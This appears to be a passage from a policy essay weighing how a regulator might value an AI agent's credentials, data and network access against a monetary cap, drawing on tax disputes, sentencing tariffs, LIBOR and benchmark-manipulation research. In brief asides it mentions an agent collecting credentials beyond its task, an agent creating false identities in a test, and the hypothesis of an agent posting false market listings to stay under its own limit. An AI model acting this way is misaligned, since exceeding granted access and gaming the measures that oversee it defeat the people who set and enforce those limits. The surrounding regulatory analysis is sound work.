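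To support its position, the IRS also valued the right to use the art for only ten years, and arrived at 55.8395% of the full value. That looks like a mistake. At 6% interest,

$$\frac{1}{1.06^{10}} \approx 0.558395$$

is the present value of receiving the art after ten years, while the right to use it during those years is worth the remaining 44.1605%. The exact match suggests that somebody read the wrong column of a table. The method could still help with a login that a deployer lends to its agent for a fixed period, but the regulator would first need a price for permanent access.

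### The collage with the eagle

In the dispute over Robert Rauschenberg's "Canyon", the owners were closer to the position of an ordinary deployer, because they did not intend to sell. "Canyon" is a 1959 collage that includes a stuffed bald eagle, and US law makes it a crime to sell one. When the art dealer Ileana Sonnabend died in 2007, her children inherited the work. Three appraisers, including the auction house Christie's, valued it at zero.

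Cohen (2012), in *Art's Sale Value?*, reports that the IRS first sent the family an unsigned draft valuation of $15 million. After the family refused to pay, the IRS raised the figure to $65 million and demanded $29.2 million in tax. It also sought penalties, which different accounts put at between almost $11 million and $17 million.

The $65 million came from a panel of art experts who advise the IRS. Stephanie Barron, a museum curator on the panel, told Cohen that they ignored the law on eagles and looked at the prices of comparable works, as accountants may do when a market is inactive. Yet under the IRS's own guidelines, taxpayers should take account of any restrictions on selling. According to the family's lawyer, a former IRS official had suggested that "a recluse billionaire in China might want to buy it and hide it". Barron said she hadn't considered such a buyer.

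James Joseph, a tax lawyer whom Cohen interviewed, agreed that the IRS had taxed contraband at its market value, but he knew of no case in which it had assumed that taxpayers would break the law to raise the value of their property. The smuggler in Florida was already on his way to a sale, whereas Sonnabend's children would have had to commit a crime to get any money for "Canyon".

The hospital in the earlier example, which won't sell its agent's administrator login, is in a similar position. Under the heirs' appraisers' approach, the login would be worth nothing and wouldn't count toward a money cap. Under the IRS's approach, its value would depend on what an imaginary criminal buyer would pay.

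The case settled, so no court decided between the two. According to *"Canyon" Update* (O'Donnell, 2012), the family agreed in November 2012 to give "Canyon" to the Museum of Modern Art in New York and to claim no charitable deduction for it. The family paid no tax on the work, according to *Sonnabend Case Settles* (Mahon, 2012). *PhoneDog v. Kravitz*, the dispute over Twitter followers, also settled without a ruling on value.

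### A fixed $500 for each credential

US federal judges consult sentencing guidelines that recommend longer sentences for larger losses. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge in most theft cases makes a reasonable estimate of the loss, starting with the property's market value. If that value is impractical to determine or doesn't reflect the harm, the judge can use the victim's replacement cost. Stolen drugs count at their estimated street value. In hacking cases, the loss includes the victim's lost revenue and the costs of responding to the attack and restoring its systems.

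For stolen card numbers and other "access devices", the manual instead counts any unauthorised charges as part of the loss and sets a minimum of $500 per device, so nobody has to study the criminal market, where a stolen account typically costs about $7.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Ivonne Lezcano* (2025) shows how the calculation works. The defendant had made $23,450.44 in fraudulent purchases and also held stolen details that counted as 62 devices:

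$$62 \times \$500 + \$23{,}450.44 = \$54{,}450.44$$

She objected to the use of the $500 figure, but the sentencing court overruled her.

The minimum can greatly exceed the actual loss. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal* describes a fraud in which criminals stole over $1.4 million from nearly 120,000 victims. If each victim had one card, the minimum loss would be almost $60 million, more than 40 times the amount stolen. The minimum can also apply to credentials that no longer work, because the definition of an unauthorised access device includes expired, revoked and cancelled ones, according to *United States of America v. Luis Jose Ruiz Gainza*.

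In *United States v Riccardi*, the Sixth Circuit criticised the $500 minimum in a case about stolen gift cards. The trial court had counted each card as a $500 loss whatever it was worth, for a total of $752,500. The appeals court remarked that no dictionary defines "loss" this way. The $500 figure appears only in the commentary to the sentencing guidelines, which may interpret the guidelines but can't add to them. A legislature could avoid these objections by putting its tariff in the statute and calling it a tariff rather than a measure of loss.

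A tariff also needs regular updating, because a limit can loosen if the official price and the threshold don't change together. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, raises the loss at which sentences begin to increase from $6,500 to $9,000 to account for inflation. It does not change the $500 minimum per device, which the same adjustment and rounding would have made $700. Someone whose loss came only from the minimum could previously hold 13 devices before the recommended sentence increased, and can now hold 18.

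The guidelines also raise the offence level by six, whatever the financial loss, when a hacking offence substantially disrupts critical infrastructure such as a water supply or emergency service. In the 2026 table, a loss of just over $55,000 brings the same increase. Misusing someone's login to a flood-warning system could therefore lead to a long sentence even if the login had cost very little.

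### Whether a deployer could know in advance

People need to be able to find out what a law requires before they act. In the United States, this is part of the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court explained in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that a law must give an ordinary person a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and must give officials standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague to do either.

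Valuing stolen goods and drugs raises this problem less. Ditata's possession of the certificates was unlawful whatever they were worth, and Islam could have avoided a confiscation order by not importing heroin. The value mainly affected how serious the crime was, which court could hear it or how much the offender had to pay. Under a cap, the value would decide whether the deployer had done anything wrong. With a $50,000 cap, for example, an agent would be unlawful if its customer records were valued at $51,000 but not if they were valued at $49,000.

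A court also has time to hear evidence about one set of goods on one date, whereas a deployer would need a valuation before its agent saved the next file and a new one whenever prices changed. The "Canyon" dispute suggests that expert opinions would be little help, since the family had three professional valuations of zero and the tax authority still valued the work at $65 million.

Some uncertainty is acceptable in law. Tax law routinely depends on market values, and in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Supreme Court said the test for vagueness is less strict for business regulation, partly because companies can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. A cap based on market prices might therefore survive a constitutional challenge, especially if deployers could get a binding valuation from the regulator in advance. But the sentencing guidelines are weak support for a cap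 based on a "reasonable estimate", because they are advisory and the Supreme Court held in *Beckles v. United States* (2017) that nobody can challenge them for vagueness.

A fixed tariff would remove the uncertainty about prices. At $500 each, the 203 credentials of the retailer's sales agent come to $101,500, so its deployer would know before switching the agent on that it exceeded the $50,000 cap. The deployer wouldn't need an expert, and an overnight change in prices on a criminal forum would not affect the result.

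The tariff would still need a definition of one credential. If an agent renewed a short-lived token every hour and each new token counted separately, its total would rise by $12,000 a day without any increase in its access. The guidelines' definition wouldn't settle this, because it covers unauthorised devices, and a deployer's agent mostly uses logins it has permission to use.

Changes to the tariff would also need a start date. When the Commission raised its fines for 2026, it told courts to keep using the earlier fine tables for offences committed between November 2015 and the end of October 2026. A cap could similarly protect deployers by giving them time to reduce their agents' holdings after an official price rises.

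Even with a clear tariff, a deployer needs a reliable inventory of what its agent has picked up. If an agent gathered credentials that its task didn't require, as in the Hugging Face incident, a deployer without such an inventory could know the price of every credential and still not know that the agent had exceeded the cap.

A tariff can also give fair notice without being accurate. With a $50,000 cap and a flat $500 per credential, an agent with 99 payroll passwords would comply, while one with 101 passwords to staff canteen menus would break the law.

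## Could a regulator build a reference price that a cap can rest on?

A regulator could try to calculate official prices from market data if it wanted finer distinctions than a flat $500 per credential and didn't want to rely on one security company's average. Each would be a reference price, a published price that a rule requires people to use when they value something.

The regulator would choose which venues to watch, collect listings or sales, sort them into comparable classes, drop outliers and take a median. It would also need a minimum number of prices, a way to average over time, and rules for publishing and revising the results. Financial regulators wrote standards for this kind of work after banks manipulated one of the world's most widely used reference prices.

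### LIBOR and the standards that followed

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks reported their rates, and an administrator removed the extremes and averaged the rest. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that $200 trillion of contracts depended on LIBOR.

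Banks had two reasons to misreport. Reporting a low rate made a bank look healthier during the financial crisis, and a small change in LIBOR could earn the bank a profit on contracts it already held. In one email investigators found, a trader told the person who submitted the bank's rate that the New York desk "would like setting to be as low as possible".

US and UK regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion between June 2012 and February 2013, according to IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, drew up the principles in response to such cases. The principles are recommendations and exclude figures that a national authority produces for public policy, such as a consumer price index, so they might not apply to an official price for logins. A deployer facing a penalty could still reasonably expect that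 price to be at least as sound as the ones banks use.

IOSCO's principles require a benchmark to rest on an active market with observable sales between independent buyers and sellers. On days with few or no sales, the administrator can use offers or extrapolate from earlier sales, provided the market is active. IOSCO lets administrators of small benchmarks apply many of its principles less strictly, but not this one.

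### Venues that keep closing

The choice of venues can greatly change a reference price. Adding DarkForums accounted for most of the fortyfold rise in Rapid7's average price for network access. A regulator could fix its list of venues in advance, but many of them would soon close.

Marjanov and Hutchings reviewed research that named 56 marketplaces, only 14 of which appeared more than once. They found opening and closing dates for 46 marketplaces, using June 2024 as the end date for those still online. The average lifetime was 78 months overall and 48 months for the 29 that had closed. The average study covered only about 17% of a market's life.

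Part of the trend towards shorter lives is unavoidable in such data, because a market that opened in 2021 and closed before June 2024 can't have lasted four years.

Suppose venues close independently and at random, after an average of *L* months. The chance that at least one of *n* venues closes within *t* months is

$$1 - e^{-nt/L}$$

If five venues last 48 months on average, the chance of losing at least one within a year is 71%. If they last 78 months on average, the chance is still 54%.

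When venues close, statisticians can use linking, which measures price changes only at venues present in both periods and applies the change to the earlier price. This would have kept DarkForums out of the comparison between 2024 and 2025. XSS had too few listings, so the new price would depend on how the regulator combined the sixfold price rise on Exploit with the halving on Breached.

| Way of combining the two forums | Change in price | New price, starting from $2,726 |
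|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by number of threads | × 4.0 | $10,937 |
| Simple average | × 3.25 | $8,860 |
| Geometric average | × 1.7 | $4,722 |

Linking is an improvement, because the retailer's sales agent would comply with its $50,000 cap at all three prices. But the highest price is still more than twice the lowest, and all three are based on just 83 threads. Linking also leaves out how expensive a new venue is when it joins the index, so the official price could stay low even if most trade moved to a more expensive market.

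### What a regulator may lawfully collect

The law makes it much easier to collect listings than sales. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) advises private security specialists who watch criminal forums. It says that someone who gains access legitimately and only reads and records open posts runs practically no risk of federal prosecution. The risk grows if they ask questions that appear to solicit a crime, or give forum members information that helps them commit one.

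Some forums require newcomers to prove that they are criminals, for example by supplying malware or stolen data. A law-abiding observer would have to stay out, so an official index would probably miss some of the most exclusive markets.

Buying stolen data is riskier. A company that buys back its own data is unlikely to be prosecuted, but one that knowingly buys somebody else's without permission may be investigated. If the data includes a trade secret, the purchase can be a crime if other conditions are met. A buyer can also face a civil penalty for paying someone under US sanctions, even without knowing who the seller was. The Duke team's test purchases from lawful data brokers would therefore be hard to repeat with stolen data.

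The guidance has no legal force and covers only US federal criminal law. It also warns that government bodies may face other legal and policy issues. The Department of Justice's *Cybersecurity Unit* page still listed it in December 2025. A legislature could give the regulator special permission to buy, but public money would then go to thieves. In a thin market, the regulator's purchases could also move the price.

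A regulator that only watches the market would mostly see asking prices. IOSCO generally ranks completed sales first, then completed sales in related markets, then firm offers that someone could accept at once, and finally other information and expert judgement. A broker's "blitz" (buy-it-now) price resembles a firm offer, but the buyer can't be sure that the broker has anything to sell. A data broker's price list better fits IOSCO's description of a firm offer.

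### Too few prices in each class

If the regulator sorted network access by three levels of privilege, three types of entry, three sizes of victim and three regions, it would have 81 classes. Rapid7's 530 threads from the second half of 2025 would provide an average of six or seven per class if every thread contained the necessary details.

Most classes would have too few prices. If brokers stated the victim's revenue as rarely as they do in Comparitech's RAMP data, the regulator could sort only about 76 of the 530 threads by size of victim, which is fewer than one per class. Using fewer classes would put more prices in each, but would again give very different systems the same value.

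Requiring a minimum number of listings would stop the regulator from publishing a price based on two or three. Even 20 independent listings give only a rough median, because the usual 95% confidence interval runs from the sixth cheapest to the sixth most expensive. Listings often aren't independent, though. Two users wrote 79% of the RAMP threads, so a minimum number of sellers would make more sense than a minimum number of listings.

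Using a median reduces the need to drop outliers but, like dropping them, largely ignores the price of rare and powerful access. Such access would need its own class, which would rarely reach the minimum count.

Averaging over time helps when the underlying data is sound. If one month's price is wrong, a 12-month average is off by only a twelfth of that error. Averaging can't fix a large error that persists. The average of Rapid7's figures for 2024 and 2025 is about $58,000, still 21 times the 2024 figure. Averaging also makes the official price lag the market, though deployers might welcome the slower changes.

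### Publishing and revising the price

IOSCO expects an administrator to publish, with each figure, the number and volume of transactions, the range of prices and the share of each type of data used. For network access, the regulator would often have to report that it had not confirmed any sales.

Researchers often keep the names of criminal markets secret, partly to avoid sending them customers or provoking retaliation. Marjanov and Hutchings note that this makes studies harder to repeat. Publishing the names in an official index would advertise the markets, but a deployer would find it hard to challenge the index without them.

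The reference price might also help criminals. Duffie, Dworczak and Zhu (2017), in *Benchmarks in Search Markets*, show in a theoretical model that a published benchmark can increase trade, match customers with more efficient dealers and reduce search costs. These are benefits in a lawful market, but an official price for stolen logins could help buyers avoid overpaying and make the logins easier to trade. The added effect may be small, since security companies already publish average prices.

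IOSCO also expects notice and consultation before important changes in method, and a plan for what happens if a benchmark ends. A source can disappear suddenly, as RAMP did when the FBI seized it, so the law would need a fallback, such as the last published price. It would also need a rule for corrections. If a corrected price could make last year's holdings unlawful, a deployer could never be sure it had complied. The published price would probably have to stand for its whole period, even if it later proved wrong.

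### False listings

Anyone whose legal position depends on a price has a reason to move it. A deployer close to the cap would want low official prices, and a competitor might want high ones. An AI agent trying to stay under its own limit could also post false listings. No such case is known, but an agent created false identities during AISI's test, so fake participants are possible.

Duffie and Dworczak study how to design a benchmark when traders have such motives. In their model, an administrator estimates the true price by weighting each trade according to its size:

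$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i) X_i$$

Here *X* is the price of a trade, *s* is its size and *f* is the weight the administrator gives to trades of that size. A trader who wants to raise the benchmark has to buy at an inflated price. The trader loses money on that trade but may gain more on other contracts tied to the benchmark.

They find that manipulation is unavoidable when the possible gain is large compared with the cost of manipulating, the average size of a trade and the number of trades, so thin markets are vulnerable. The loans behind LIBOR were tiny compared with the contracts that used it. A cap could create the same imbalance. If 100,000 deployers each had $10,000 of measured network access, the official price would govern $1 billion of holdings, about 70 times the $14 million in payments to brokers that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

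They conclude that a robust benchmark must give almost no weight to small trades, because these are cheap to fake. They mention reports that oil traders sold a small amount at a loss to lower the published price, then bought shiploads at that price. By the same reasoning, a listing that nobody has bought should get no weight, since its seller has risked no money. An index of network access would then have almost no data.

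If traders can secretly split large trades into small ones, the best formula of the kind Duffie and Dworczak consider is an average weighted by trade volume. The journal version of their paper, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also identifies a formula that withstands a certain form of collusion. Both formulas need completed trades.

A median might be a safer reference price. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) compares benchmarks by how much it costs to push them to a chosen price. The manipulator pays a fixed charge for each price moved, plus an amount that rises with how far it moves. The mean is best when there is no fixed charge, the median is best when only the fixed charge matters, and an average that drops the extremes is best when both matter, at least when the true prices are all the same. A false listing costs the same to post whatever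 price it shows, so the median is the best choice under this model.

That protection is weaker against low prices. The model assumes that genuine prices are spread evenly around their centre, whereas asking prices are lopsided and can't go below zero. To pull the median of *n* genuine listings down to the price that a share *q* of them fall below, a manipulator has to add *m* cheaper listings, where

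$$m = (1 - 2q)\,n$$

If there were 530 genuine listings, adding 265 false ones priced close to zero would pull the median down to the original 25th percentile. If the median was $1,300 and the 25th percentile was $700, the official price would fall by 46%. The same false listings would lower the mean by only a third. But a single false listing at $10 million would raise the mean by almost $19,000 and barely affect the median. The median therefore protects better against sellers who exaggerate their prices than against a deployer who wants a low price.

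Even if each false listing needed its own account, 265 accounts would cost less than $4,000 at the $15 price reported for new accounts on other sites. In a class with only 20 listings, ten accounts would be enough. The regulator could ignore new sellers, but it would also lose genuine prices, because criminals often change names.

The law could punish manipulation. IOSCO recommends this for financial benchmarks, and in April 2013 the UK made it a crime to give false or misleading statements when setting LIBOR. The threat might deter a known company with a business to lose, but it would be much harder to prove who had posted an anonymous advertisement.

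### Where accounting rules would place these prices

Accountants often have to value things that seldom trade. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* (IFRS 13) defines fair value as the price a holder would receive in an orderly sale on the day of valuation. It applies only to financial reports, but its ranking of evidence is useful for judging a reference price.

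Level 1 evidence is an unadjusted price for an identical item, such as a listed share, in an active market that the company can use. Level 2 covers other observable evidence, including prices for similar items or prices from inactive markets. Level 3 covers estimates based on evidence that nobody can observe in a market. The weakest important evidence determines the level of the whole valuation.

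A price from an inactive market can therefore reach Level 2. But if the accountant has to make a large adjustment based on judgement, the valuation drops to Level 3. A third party's published average doesn't improve the evidence, because its level depends on the prices behind it.

Forced sales don't count as orderly. Grant Thornton's *Insights into IFRS 13* (2021) explains that fair value is not a liquidation price, and Moore Global's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* adds that an orderly sale allows the seller an appropriate amount of time. A thief who has to sell a password before its owner changes it has little time to find the best buyer, so the sale resembles a forced one, although accountants didn't write the rule for stolen goods.

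A bigger problem is that the IFRS Foundation's standard requires a company to have access to the market whose price it uses. The standard also requires the valuation to consider only legally permissible uses of the asset. A lawful deployer can't sell its agent's logins on a criminal forum, and extortion isn't a permissible use.

The table gives a likely level for each kind of holding, first without these legal limits and then with them. The levels are judgements by analogy, and an accountant might place some holdings differently.

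| Holding | Closest price evidence | Ignoring legal limits | Applying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Brokers' asking prices | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Account logins | Posted prices for stolen profiles | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Stored data | Data brokers' price lists | Level 2 for simple records | Level 3 in most cases |
| Audience reach | Asking prices for accounts | Level 3 | Level 3 |

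Network access ranks low because every network is different and the regulator would have to adjust for details that listings omit. Logins rank higher, until the legal limits apply, because the shop that Campobasso and Allodi studied had posted prices and visible sales. Audience reach would need a large, unobservable adjustment for fake and inactive followers.

Stored data is the strongest candidate for Level 2, since brokers trade it lawfully. But brokers' price lists show what a customer pays, while fair value is what the holder could receive by selling. The brokers that sold to the Duke team banned resale, so a deployer would have to estimate a sale price by judgement.

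A Level 3 value is acceptable in company accounts, where readers can see how uncertain it is. Disclosing that uncertainty would not help with a cap, because the deployer either complies or breaks the law.

### Four ways to design the limit

The regulator could use a floating index, updating the official price with the market, perhaps every quarter. It could instead use a fixed tariff and set each price once a year. It could also treat the market price as a floor and assign a higher value to dangerous holdings. Or it could set separate limits on accesses, logins, records and followers, without converting them into money.

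| Design | Certainty for the deployer | Cost | Ease of evasion | Relevance to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating index | Low | High | High | Low |
| Annual tariff | High within the year | Moderate | Moderate | Depends on how officials set it |
| Market price as a floor | Moderate | High | Moderate | Potentially high |
| Separate limits | High | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

The floating index looks like the worst option. The regulator would have to monitor several criminal markets all year, and a deployer could still break the law because of a price change or a stranger's false listings. The index's main advantage is that it responds quickly to price changes, but this also loosens the cap whenever prices fall.

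An annual tariff needs far less data. Officials could look at market prices once a year and give more weight to the damage a holding could do. False listings would matter less because officials could reject them, but this would give officials more discretion and deployers more reason to lobby them. Deployers could also choose holdings that the tariff undervalues, for up to a year before officials corrected the tariff.

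With a market floor, the official value would be

$$v = \max(p, a)$$

where *p* is the market price and *a* is the regulator's own assessment of the danger. A login to a flood-warning system might have a market price of $50 and an assessed value of $20,000, so it would count as $20,000. This handles dangerous access with few buyers better than an index would. But the assessment does nearly all the work, and the regulator would have to assess many individual systems. The floor matters only when the market price is higher than the assessment, which might simply mean that sellers are asking too much.

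Separate limits are the easiest to check. Suppose the law allowed each agent five network accesses, 250 logins, 600,000 customer records and 150,000 followers. The retailer's sales agent would comply regardless of what its holdings cost, and its deployer could confirm this by counting them.

This design has its own faults. An agent that needs six network accesses but no customer data would break the law, while another could reach all four limits and comply. The law would also have to classify logins by how much power they give an agent. Officials would have to set the limits, but they could base them on what an agent could do with each kind of holding, without knowing what a thief would pay for it.
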